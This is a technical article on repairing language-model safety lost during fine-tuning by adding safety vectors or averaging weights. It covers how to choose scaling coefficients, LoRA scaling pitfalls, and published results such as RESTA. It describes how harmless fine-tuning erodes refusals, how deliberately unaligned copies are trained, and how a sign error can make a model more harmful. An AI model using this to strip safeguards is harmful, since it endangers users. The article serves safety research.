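# Scaling coefficients and the safety–utility trade-off when language-model safety is restored by weight arithmetic

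## Restoring safety by adding or subtracting weights

Weight arithmetic can repair a language model that has become more willing to answer harmful requests after extra training. The method subtracts the weights of an unsafe copy of a related model from those of a safe copy, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the damaged model, which needs no retraining. The coefficient is hard to choose because too small a value leaves the model answering harmful requests, while too large a value can make it worse at its job or cause it to refuse harmless requests.

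Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Most of the models discussed here have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training data more probable. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text but little about what to refuse. They then train it for safety, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization, which use people's preferences between answers to make the model more likely to give helpful replies and refuse harmful requests. This produces the aligned model, whose safety can be rather shallow. Researchers cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) trace the effects of safety training mainly to the first few tokens (word pieces) of an answer and to sparse regions of the weights.

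A company that wants the model for a particular job then trains it further on examples of that job. This is fine-tuning, and in terms of weights it is just another change:

fine-tuned = aligned + update

The training objective contains only the probability of the example answers, so no term in it protects the refusals. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which makes fine-tuning less computationally demanding by freezing each original weight matrix W and training two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. After training, developers can add that product to the frozen matrix, giving W + BA, so a LoRA fine-tune is still a weight change they can scale, add or subtract.

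### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Training a model on harmful answers makes it harmful, and even ordinary data can have this effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. Of the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions, 0.3% got the worst harmfulness score before training and 16.1% did afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same data raised the figure from 5.5% to 31.8%.

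Newer models behave much the same way. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a request for how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it still refused. Across the models, general instruction data caused most of the rise in compliance and narrow task data mostly had little effect, though GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

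How much fine-tuning damages safety is hard to predict. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 of 16 harmless fine-tunes lowered a model's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks. The drops ranged from 0.3 to 64.5 points, and both extremes came from training on code. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with a different random seed, harmful compliance typically changed by about 5 points and in the worst case by 26, so two models trained with the same recipe may need different amounts of repair.

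Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests without removing its ability to distinguish them from harmless ones, so a repair may not need to restore that ability. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, on the aligned model, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the last token before the answer begins, and it shrank most in the models that had become most compliant. In the *DataShield* (2026) experiments, the two kinds of request also remained distinguishable after harmless fine-tuning, while the tendency to comply increased.

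The probe result is mildly encouraging for restoring safety with a small edit, since much of what the model needs to behave safely seems to be intact. But a probe only shows what information the internal states carry, and the model may not use that information. The result also doesn't show that the missing piece lies along any particular direction in the weights.

### Task arithmetic

The idea of editing behaviour by adding and subtracting weights goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their basic object is the task vector: take a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and subtract, entry by entry, the weights it had before. The vector has one entry for every weight in the model. It can then go into any model with the same architecture:

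new weights = old weights + coefficient × task vector

With a coefficient of 1, adding the vector to the original pretrained model gives back the fine-tuned one. Adding the vectors of two tasks should give a model that can do both. For pairs of image-classification tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. Negation is more relevant here, because subtracting a task vector moves the model away from the task.

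Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on a language task close to safety repair. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which produced a model whose output was toxic 57% of the time. They then computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original GPT-2 Large, using held-out validation data to choose the scaling coefficient. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Applying a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

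Neural networks are far from linear, so doubling a coefficient doubles the change in the weights but not necessarily the change in behaviour. Weight arithmetic seems to work anyway partly because vectors for different tasks barely overlap. Ilharco and colleagues found theirs close to orthogonal (at right angles), except where the tasks were similar. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition depends on this separation, and subtracting a vector too strongly can damage abilities well beyond the target behaviour.

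### Three forms of repair

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to lost safety, in a method with the name RESTA. They add a safety vector to the fine-tuned model:

merged = fine-tuned + γ × safety vector

where the safety vector is aligned − unaligned, and the unaligned model is a copy of the aligned one with its safety deliberately trained away. Their reasoning treats the fine-tuning update as two parts: a shift the developer wanted, and an unwanted step backwards along the safety vector. Writing k for the unknown length of that backward step,

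fine-tuned = aligned + task shift − k × safety vector

and so, after the repair,

merged = aligned + task shift − (k − γ) × safety vector

If γ equals k, the repair cancels the damage and leaves the task shift unchanged. If γ is smaller, some damage remains, and if it is larger, the repair overshoots and produces weights that neither safety training nor fine-tuning reached. The algebra explains why a good γ might exist, but nobody knows k in advance, so people have to find γ by experiment. The split into damage and task shift is also an assumption, because a real update need not contain a component exactly parallel to the safety vector.

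The second form starts from the opposite difference. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, treat harmfulness as a task, compute a harm vector, unaligned − aligned, and subtract it:

merged = fine-tuned − γ × harm vector

The harm vector is the safety vector with its sign flipped, so subtracting it is the same as adding the safety vector when both come from the same two models. Unlike plain subtraction, the full method of Hazra and colleagues keeps only the largest entries of the harm vector, sets the rest to zero, and adds a second stage that steers the model's internal activations while it runs.

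Averaging, the third form, needs no unaligned model. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, blend the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

merged = (1 − λ) × aligned + λ × fine-tuned

The interpolation weight λ runs from 0 (the aligned model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The interpolated weights equal aligned + λ × (fine-tuned − aligned), so averaging shrinks the whole fine-tuning update, including the useful part. For a LoRA fine-tune, this means multiplying BA by λ. Averaging is attractive because it needs no harmful training data or third model, and because one can measure the behaviour of the models at both ends of the scale beforehand, whereas γ has no such natural end point.

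Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the aligned model, 0.50 in the unaligned model and 0.70 in the fine-tuned model. The safety vector's entry for that weight is the aligned value minus the unaligned value, which is 0.30. Adding half of this entry to the fine-tuned weight gives 0.85, which is past the aligned value. Averaging the fine-tuned and aligned weights with λ = 0.5 instead gives 0.75, and any λ between 0 and 1 keeps the weight between 0.70 and 0.80.

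Later methods mostly refine the first form by restricting what they add. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, add only the part of the safety vector that lies in a small subspace they associate with safety. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, scale the vector down in layers where it overlaps with the task update. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes a "refusal direction" from the aligned model and writes it into the fine-tuned weights.

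### Why the safety vector comes from a deliberately unaligned copy

Bhardwaj and colleagues decided against the obvious way to get a safety vector, which is to subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. Developers often release both models, so this would require no extra training. But the training between the two teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference would contain everything that turned a text predictor into a chat assistant. Adding it to a fine-tuned maths model would alter all of those behaviours at once.

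They avoid this by starting from the aligned model and removing only the safety. They fine-tune a copy on 100 harmful questions paired with answers that comply, then subtract its weights from the original's. Both models can still follow instructions and hold a conversation, so most of that ability should cancel in the subtraction, leaving a difference that mainly reflects safety. Zhou and colleagues use the same method with 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

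Zhou and colleagues argue that the safety vector still has a component that suppresses general ability, so they filter it. Wu and colleagues consider safety hard to separate cleanly from ordinary reasoning, and say that small changes in the training of the unaligned copy give inconsistent vectors. They restrict that training to a linear approximation around the aligned weights, hoping to get a purer vector. Two groups that start from the same aligned model but use different harmful data or more training steps also get vectors of different lengths, so a γ of 0.5 may not represent the same change to the weights in both papers.

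Some researchers do without the unaligned copy. By default, *Safe LoRA* (2024) uses the released pretrained and chat models, because the pretrained model worked about as well as a deliberately unaligned one. But it uses the difference between their weights to filter a LoRA update and never adds that difference to a model, so the result is weak evidence that adding it would be safe. Seth and colleagues instead give an instruct model further preference training and use the resulting change in weights as the safety vector. Their preference data cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the vector mixes the two, which Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to avoid.

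### Three measurements and a frontier

To judge a repaired model one needs at least three numbers.

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged harmful, usually by another language model. Hazra and colleagues call it the attack success rate, Bhardwaj and colleagues the unsafety score, and Wu and colleagues the unsafe rate. The counting rules also differ. Qi and colleagues count only answers that score 5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues count every answer judged unsafe and leave out those that their judge, GPT-4, declines to label.

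Task accuracy is the model's score on the task the developer fine-tuned it for, such as the share of maths problems it solves. The term applies a little more loosely to tasks with no single right answer, such as medical dialogue, where Farn and colleagues score how closely the model's reply resembles a reference reply.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It is needed alongside the harmful-compliance rate because a model that refuses everything scores zero on the latter. Task accuracy may not reveal over-refusal either, because few maths problems sound dangerous. Seth and colleagues measure over-refusal on harmless prompts with alarming wording, and exclude it from their average refusal rate so that needless refusals do not count as safety.

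These measures usually pull against each other, so a sweep (a series of tests at different coefficients) rarely produces one winner. It can still rule settings out. Here is a sweep with invented numbers:

| γ | Harmful-compliance rate (lower is better) | Task accuracy (higher is better) | Over-refusal rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 58% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 52% | 15% |
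| 1.5 | 6% | 40% | 35% |

At γ = 1.5 the model is worse on every measure than at γ = 1.0, so there is no reason to choose it. Moving from 0 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 1.0, reduces harmful compliance but also lowers accuracy and increases needless refusals. The settings 0, 0.5 and 1.0 form the safety–utility frontier, or Pareto frontier, which is the set of settings that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

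A model can be on the frontier and still be unsafe. The unrepaired model (γ = 0) answers 30% of harmful requests, but it is on the frontier because it has the best accuracy and the fewest needless refusals. The frontier also depends on which measures it includes. Suppose another method reached 2% harmful compliance and 53% accuracy but refused 60% of harmless requests. On a plot of only harmful compliance and accuracy, γ = 1.0 would no longer be on the frontier, and readers would not see the new method's high refusal rate.

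## Putting coefficients from different papers on one scale

The same γ can change one model's weights far more than another's because safety vectors differ in length. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding γ times the vector moves the weights a distance of γ × norm.

The vector's norm depends on how the researchers trained the unaligned copy. Zhou and colleagues used five times as many harmful questions as Bhardwaj and colleagues and trained on them for three epochs. More training usually increases the norm, though the learning rate also affects it.

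The problem can arise within one paper. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed one safety vector for LoRA fine-tunes and another for full fine-tunes, and set γ to 0.5 for both. On CATQA, their own set of harmful questions, average harmful compliance fell from 33.6% to 13.2% in the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.7% in the fully fine-tuned ones. Fully fine-tuned models might respond better to the repair, or their safety vector might have been longer, so that the same γ changed the weights more.

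### The relative step

A more comparable number is the length of the repair as a proportion of the length of the fine-tuning change:

relative step = (γ × norm of the safety vector) ÷ norm of (fine-tuned − aligned)

Suppose two groups repair the same model, whose weights moved a distance of 4 during fine-tuning. One group's safety vector has a norm of 2 and the other's has a norm of 6.

| Norm of safety vector | γ | Distance moved | Relative step |
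|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

With the same γ, the second group moves the model three times as far, so the first group would need a γ of 1.5 to match the second group's step at γ = 0.5. The relative step also depends on how far fine-tuning moved the model. If fine-tuning had moved the second group's model a distance of 12, the relative step at γ = 0.5 would be only 0.25.

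Equal relative steps move the same model an equal distance in weight space, but they produce identical repairs only if the safety vectors point in the same direction. Vectors from different training data don't. A single norm for the whole model also doesn't show which layers changed.

The relative step does offer a rough warning of overshoot. The earlier algebra split the fine-tuning change into a task shift and a backward step of k × safety vector, which a γ equal to k would cancel. If the task shift is at right angles to the safety vector, Pythagoras' theorem gives

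(norm of fine-tuning change)² = (norm of task shift)² + (k × norm of safety vector)²

The backward step therefore can't be longer than the whole fine-tuning change, so the γ that cancels that step has a relative step of at most 1, and anything above 1 overshoots. Real vectors won't meet the right-angle condition exactly, so a relative step of 1.2 is a reason to examine the model more closely, not proof that something is wrong.

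Some methods edit one of the vectors before the repair, and this changes its norm. Hazra and colleagues, for example, keep only the largest entries of their harm vector, which reduces its norm. A vector with entries 4, 2, 2 and 1 has a norm of 5, and keeping only the 4 reduces the norm to 4. The reduction is modest because the largest entries contribute most of the norm, but the norm to use is still the one after trimming.

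In some experiments Bhardwaj and colleagues edit the fine-tuning change instead, using DARE (drop and rescale). It sets a random 30% of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.7. On average this makes the fine-tuning change about 20% longer, so the same γ gives a relative step about 16% smaller.

### Averaging as subtraction

Averaging the fine-tuned model with the aligned one looks like a different operation, but it fits on the same scale. Rearranging the formula gives

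(1 − λ) × aligned + λ × fine-tuned = fine-tuned − (1 − λ) × (fine-tuned − aligned)

Averaging therefore subtracts a fraction 1 − λ of the fine-tuning change. That fraction is the relative step, so we can calculate it from λ without measuring any norms. For example, a λ of 0.7 gives a relative step of 0.3.

Averaging is a special case of adding a safety vector. If the fine-tuned model replaces the unaligned copy, the safety vector becomes aligned − fine-tuned, and adding γ times that vector to the fine-tuned model gives the same result as averaging with λ = 1 − γ. At γ = 1 this returns the aligned model. With a separately trained unaligned copy, γ = 1 gives fine-tuned + aligned − unaligned, which is a new model, so γ has no natural end point.

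For averages like those of Farn and colleagues, the behaviour of the two original models doesn't guarantee that a model between them will behave well. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which networks that shared part of their training kept their accuracy when averaged, while networks trained entirely separately lost theirs. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version share all their training up to the start of fine-tuning, which makes averaging more likely to work.

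### Weights on three models

Some papers give a separate weight for each model instead of a γ. When Zhou and colleagues ran the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues for comparison, they used weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the fine-tuned, aligned and unaligned models:

merged = fine-tuned + aligned − unaligned = fine-tuned + 1 × (aligned − unaligned)

This is γ = 1, twice the value that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. The relative step may have been more or less than twice as large, because the models and the harmful training data also differed.

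The conversion works for any three weights that add up to 1. The coefficient γ is the negative of the weight on the unaligned model. If the weight on the fine-tuned model is below 1, the merge also includes some averaging. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.6 and −0.3 add 0.3 of the safety vector and remove 0.3 of the fine-tuning change. If the weights don't add up to 1, the merge also scales the whole model up or down, and no value of γ describes it.

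The scaling factor α in Zhou and colleagues' own method stretches some directions of the safety vector more than others, so it isn't a γ either. The weighted directions enter the projection formula twice, so the strongest direction grows by a factor of α². An α of 1.5 therefore multiplies that direction by 2.25 and leaves the weakest one they keep unchanged.

### The LoRA scaling trap

LoRA has a similar squaring problem, and here it can be an outright mistake. Software often stores the update's two matrices, B and A, separately. If someone multiplies both by γ, the model receives

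(γB)(γA) = γ² × BA

Multiplying both A and B by γ scales the update BA by γ², so a γ of 0.5 acts like 0.25 and a γ of 2 acts like 4. The mistake has no effect at γ = 1, so a test at that value won't reveal it. Multiplying only B by γ gives the intended update, as does computing BA first and scaling the result.

Scaling both matrices is a more dangerous mistake when the coefficient is negative. Negating both leaves the output unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023) negates only B. Someone who tried to subtract half a harm vector by multiplying both matrices by −0.5 would add a quarter of it, making the model more harmful.

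Common software can produce this error. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, a documentation page for a library of small add-on modules, describes a default that applies the same weights to the A matrices and the B matrices and sums each kind separately. Suppose a user combines a task update (weight 1) with a safety update (weight γ) in this way. The result is

task BA + γ² × safety BA + γ × (task B × safety A + safety B × task A)

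The safety update has the wrong size, and the last two products belong to neither update. AdapterHub also offers an option that applies a negative weight only to B, which corrects the sign. According to Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, some merging options in the PEFT library work on the separate matrices and others on their product, so users need to check which one they have chosen.

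Doubling B and halving A leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged, but it can change the result of a merge that sums the A matrices and the B matrices separately. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) demonstrates this with LoraHub, which merges this way. Such a rescaling changed LoraHub's merged model, while ordinary task arithmetic, which adds the products, gave the same model each time. Concatenating the matrices also gives the exact sum of the products, but the resulting matrices are larger.

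The norm of a LoRA safety vector also depends on a scaling factor. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the library multiplies each update BA by the setting lora_alpha divided by the rank (the inner dimension that B and A share). A variant divides lora_alpha by the square root of the rank instead. With lora_alpha at 32 and a rank of 16, the update is 2 times BA in the standard version and 8 times BA in the variant. Omitting this factor would make the relative step wrong by the same factor.

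### Predicting a good coefficient

A sweep requires a separate evaluation for every setting, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. Their work is about merging in general, mostly to combine the skills of several models, rather than safety repair.

Yadav and colleagues recommend a fixed coefficient of 1 for TIES, their method for merging several fine-tuned models. TIES keeps the largest 20% of each task vector's entries, chooses whether each weight should go up or down, averages the entries that move it in that direction, and multiplies the result by the coefficient. To find a default, they searched from 0.8 to 3.0 on eleven small fine-tunes of one language model. Values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 did equally well, and they chose 1 for simplicity.

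They then applied the default to models they hadn't used in the search. For one large vision model it matched the tuned settings, at 86.0% average accuracy. For the language model T5-base it scored 69.7%, against 73.9% with tuning. The gap was larger for ordinary task arithmetic on a smaller vision model, which scored 60.4% with the recommended coefficient of 0.4 and 70.1% with a tuned one. In another of their experiments, fixing the coefficient at 1 lowered the score from 70.7 to 65.5. This is hard to reconcile with the search, which had favoured 1 on the same kind of small fine-tunes.

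The default also applies only to TIES. TIES averages the task vectors, while task arithmetic adds them, so Yadav and colleagues treat a coefficient of 1 in TIES as similar to 1 divided by the number of tasks in task arithmetic. When they merged seven tasks, the best coefficient was 1.7 for TIES and 0.5 for task arithmetic.

Sui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CORAM*, calculate the coefficient from the number of models, N:

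coefficient = κ × √N

Their coefficient λ is a multiplier, not an interpolation weight. The factor of √N corrects for the way averaging shortens vectors. If N updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√N as long as each of them, so multiplying by √N restores the original length. In four of their settings, the measured shrinkage was within 10% of this prediction.

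The other factor, κ, comes from experiment. It is about 1.15 when the updates have similar lengths and 0.5 when the lengths are very uneven. One can compare the lengths before evaluating any merged model. For five models with updates of similar length, the rule gives a coefficient of 1.15 × √5, or about 2.6. In all the tests, the rule's coefficient scored within 0.72 points of the best one found in a sweep.

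That margin is probably too favorable, because Sui and colleagues chose the two values of κ after seeing sweeps on the same base models. They based the value of 0.5 on only one model, Gemma-2-9B, where the largest update, measured relative to the original weights, was about 16 times the smallest. In the other base models the ratio was between 1.3 and 3.5, and nobody knows what κ should be for ratios between 3.5 and 16.

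The rule doesn't apply to safety repair, because adding one safety vector involves no averaging and so no shrinkage to reverse. The rule also aims for the best average score across several skills. Safety was one of five skills in two of the test suites, so a good average could hide a poor safety score.

A prediction based only on lengths can also fail because of how the model was trained. In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) train updates to work at full strength and fail at any other, to stop people from merging released models without permission. Each training step lowers the model's error with the update at its normal size and raises the error with the update at a randomly chosen larger or smaller size.

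On eight image-classification tasks, protected updates averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone, the same as ordinary ones. When eight updates were merged by task arithmetic, using the coefficient that did best on validation data, average accuracy was 48.3% if all eight were ordinary and 23.1% if one was protected. The original model, with no fine-tuning, averaged 42.5%. Mixing protected and ordinary updates also made Llama-3.1-8B's performance on maths problems collapse.

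Averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned original shrinks the fine-tuning update in this way, so it would probably ruin a model with this protection. Adding a safety vector doesn't shrink the update, but Jang and colleagues didn't test that kind of repair. By contrast, unprotected updates in their experiments mostly lost accuracy gradually as they shrank.

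## How harmful compliance and task accuracy change as the coefficient rises

As the coefficient rises in a typical sweep, harmful compliance falls steeply and then levels off, while task accuracy holds steady and then drops. Vector lengths help to compare coefficients, but the effect of a coefficient on a model's answers has to be measured.

### Why the first steps tend to be cheap

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' algebra, a repair is exact when γ equals k, the distance fine-tuning moved the model backward along the safety vector. Because k differs between fine-tunes, no single γ suits every model. If a maths model lost 0.4 of the safety vector and a coding model lost 0.9, a γ of 0.5 would overcorrect the maths model by 0.1 and undercorrect the coding model by 0.4.

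This describes the weights. To predict behaviour, one also needs to know how the task and the refusals respond to a change in the weights. Task loss measures how improbable the model makes the correct answers. For a small γ, a Taylor expansion around the fine-tuned weights gives

task loss at γ ≈ task loss at 0 + aγ + bγ²

Here a is the slope of the loss in the direction of the safety vector, and b is half the curvature in that direction. Training moves the weights towards a low point of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. A well-trained model should therefore have a small a, and most of the damage comes from bγ². Halving γ then cuts the damage to about a quarter.

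The slope is rarely exactly zero, because developers stop training early and the test loss reaches its minimum at slightly different weights than the training loss. If the slope a is negative, a small repair improves task performance.

Harmful compliance follows a different curve. As γ rises, the model refuses more of the harmful requests it previously answered. Once it refuses most of them, raising γ further changes few responses, so the curve levels off at some floor. In the invented example below, compliance starts at 34% with a floor of 2%, and each increase of 0.25 in γ halves the distance to the floor. For the task, a is 0.02 and b is 0.08.

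| γ | Harmful compliance | Rise in task loss since γ = 0 | Loss added per point of compliance removed in the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.21 | 0.073 |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 lowers harmful compliance by 24 points and increases the loss by 0.03. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 lowers harmful compliance by only 1.5 points and increases the loss by 0.11, so the loss increases almost sixty times as much for each point removed.

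A small γ can reduce harmful compliance with little loss of accuracy only if the model starts refusing some harmful requests at low γ. If it starts refusing nearly all of them at about the same γ, compliance stays flat, drops suddenly and flattens again. A small γ then barely reduces compliance, and a sweep with few settings could miss the drop.

The expansion also works only over a limited range, because it omits terms in γ³ and higher powers, which eventually dominate. Wu and colleagues note that their linear approximation, which drops the γ² term as well, holds only for infinitesimally small updates. Nobody can calculate in advance where the quadratic version fails for a given model, but one can test it. In the example, the loss rises by 0.01 at γ = 0.25 and by 0.03 at γ = 0.5. Those two measurements determine a and b, which give a predicted rise of 0.10 at γ = 1. If the measured rise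 there is 0.30, the expansion has become inaccurate somewhere before γ = 1.

Accuracy can also behave differently from loss. The model's top answer may stay correct while its probability falls, so the loss can rise slowly for a while with no change in accuracy. Once the model starts refusing maths problems or repeating itself, accuracy can fall much faster than a quadratic would predict.

### The RESTA experiments

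Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on five datasets: Alpaca instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, a set of coding exercises, and GSM8K. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning on each dataset, which produced ten models, and repaired all ten with γ = 0.5. They then used GPT-4 to judge the answers to CATQA and to about 200 questions from each of three existing sets of harmful questions.

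In the paper's headline figures, harmful compliance averaged over the three existing sets fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in the LoRA models and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones. The 5.1% comes from the variant that applies DARE to the fine-tuning change before the repair, while simply adding the safety vector gave 6.2%. For full fine-tuning, some of the published averages don't match the individual results, which average 10.9% before the repair and 2.0% after it. The aligned model's own rate on these questions was 1.5%, so even with these corrections, the repair brought the fully fine-tuned models close to that rate and removed most of the increase in the LoRA models.

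The headline averages leave out CATQA, which supplied the questions for building the safety vector. But CATQA has the most questions (550), and its results show how differently the ten models responded to the same γ. The aligned model complied with 2.2% of the CATQA questions.

| Fine-tuning data (task test) | Method | CATQA compliance, before → after repair | Task score: aligned / fine-tuned / repaired |
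|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (XCOPA) | LoRA | 36.0% → 15.0% | 61.4 / 65.0 / 64.2 |
| Hindi (XNLI) | LoRA | 21.2% → 6.2% | 35.6 / 41.5 / 40.6 |
| English (COPA) | LoRA | 33.2% → 13.5% | 87.0 / 90.0 / 89.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | LoRA | 46.4% → 20.9% | 11.6 / 15.9 / 14.6 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | LoRA | 31.1% → 10.5% | 22.7 / 26.4 / 26.4 |
| Chinese (XCOPA) | Full | 28.9% → 7.1% | 61.4 / 65.8 / 65.8 |
| Hindi (XNLI) | Full | 8.0% → 1.3% | 35.6 / 43.2 / 43.0 |
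| English (COPA) | Full | 34.0% → 9.4% | 87.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | Full | 27.0% → 3.9% | 11.6 / 18.3 / 17.7 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | Full | 12.9% → 1.8% | 22.7 / 31.4 / 31.8 |

A γ of 0.5 was clearly too small for the LoRA coding model, which still complied with a fifth of the questions. It was about right for the fully fine-tuned maths model, which complied with 1.8% of them, two fewer questions than the aligned model answered. This difference would be expected if k varies between models, although the experiment didn't measure k.

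Task scores fell only slightly, by 0.8 points on average in the LoRA models and by less than 0.1 in the fully fine-tuned ones. The paper reports these losses as 2.41% and 0.47%, the averages of each model's proportional loss. Averaging proportional losses gives a lot of weight to the LoRA coding model, whose score fell by 7.7% because it solved 24 of HumanEval's 164 problems instead of 26.

It may be fairer to compare the accuracy lost in the repair with the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, since that gain is the reason to fine-tune. The repair removed about 19% of the gain across the five LoRA models and about 1% for full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that LoRA training removes the slope of the training loss only in directions that its two small matrices can reach, so a may be larger for a LoRA model.

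The same γ left more harmful compliance in Vietnamese than in English. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CATQA into Vietnamese and tested the models trained on Chinese and English Alpaca. With LoRA, the two models complied with 53.6% of the Vietnamese questions before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 34.6% and 14.3% of the English originals. Someone who chose γ by testing only in English would probably set it too low for Vietnamese users.

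Only one experiment varied γ, using the model trained on Chinese Alpaca and the CATQA questions. As γ rose to about 1, task performance stayed close to the fine-tuned model's, while harmful compliance fell to about the level of the original Llama-2. For this model, then, 0.5 was a cautious choice, and a larger γ would have reduced harmful compliance further with little loss in task performance. The paper's limitations section attributes the lack of wider tests of γ to a limited budget.

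One curve for one model is weak evidence that coefficients up to 1 barely reduce task accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same method with γ = 1, the accuracy of a Llama-3.1 model that sorts questions by topic fell from 63% to 25%.

### Averaging with the aligned model

Farn and colleagues ran a much broader sweep, but for weight averaging. They tested λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, which corresponds to relative steps from 0.9 down to 0.1. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning, medical dialogue, code and software tool use. They trained every combination with three random seeds and averaged the results. WildGuard, an open classifier, labelled the answers to two sets of harmful instructions, AdvBench (520 instructions) and HEx-PHI (330 instructions).

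The paper describes the plots of task performance against harmful compliance as smooth fronts, with no sudden jumps between neighbouring values of λ. It gives exact figures only for the λ that did best on held-out task data. In the most dramatic case, training Llama-3 on medical dialogue raised its harmful compliance on HEx-PHI from 1.2% to 38.9%, and averaging lowered it to 4.1%. Averaging did not reduce task performance, as the similarity of the model's replies to the reference replies went from 0.571 to 0.574.

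In nine of the twelve combinations of model and task, the averaged model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned one. For Llama-3 on reasoning, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.2% while compliance on HEx-PHI fell from 12.4% to 6.4%. In the expansion, this can happen when a is negative. With a = −0.02 and b = 0.08, the task loss is lowest at a coefficient of 0.125 and returns to its starting value at 0.25. The fine-tuned models had probably trained past the best point for the test questions, and averaging moved them partway back. The training records support this explanation, since Farn and colleagues trained for three passes over the data but used earlier versions of the models because they performed better.

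Averaging at the chosen λ raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's reasoning accuracy from 65.9% to 67.0%. At λ = 0, only the aligned model is left, and it scored 24.2%. Accuracy must therefore fall by more than 40 points somewhere between the chosen λ and 0.

Averaging also restores the aligned model's faults. Qwen complied with 9.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions before any fine-tuning and 8.1% after training on tool use, so there was no lost safety to recover on that test. The averaged model complied with 9.4%, slightly more than either original model. The difference from the aligned model is about one answer in 330, too small to establish that compliance peaks between the two models, but the result shows that moving towards the aligned model need not reduce harmful compliance.

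### Coefficients above 1

Several groups have used coefficients above 1 in methods that add a vector, but their coefficients multiply different quantities, so a value above 1 means something different in each case.

Zhou and colleagues varied α, the weight on the strongest directions of their filtered safety vector, in a model trained to answer medical questions. They first filtered the vector heavily, so that the repair at α = 1 left the model visibly unsafe. Refusals of harmful requests rose gradually with α and came close to the aligned model's level once α exceeded 2.5. BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, fell only slightly.

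The formula squares this weight, so an α of 2.5 multiplies the strongest direction by 6.25, and results at that setting are a poor guide to the effect of a γ of 2.5. In another test, with α held at 1 and lighter filtering, the model again refused nearly all harmful requests. The large weight seems to have made up for parts of the vector that the filter had removed.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found a clearer turning point in *Safety at One Shot*. They repair a model using a single harmful request paired with a refusal. They compute the gradient for that pair, the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the refusal more probable. They keep its 20 strongest components, multiply them by a coefficient and a learning rate, and apply the result to the weights. Harmful compliance was close to zero once the coefficient passed about 0.8. Above about 1.2, task scores fell fast, mostly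 because the model began to refuse harmless requests.

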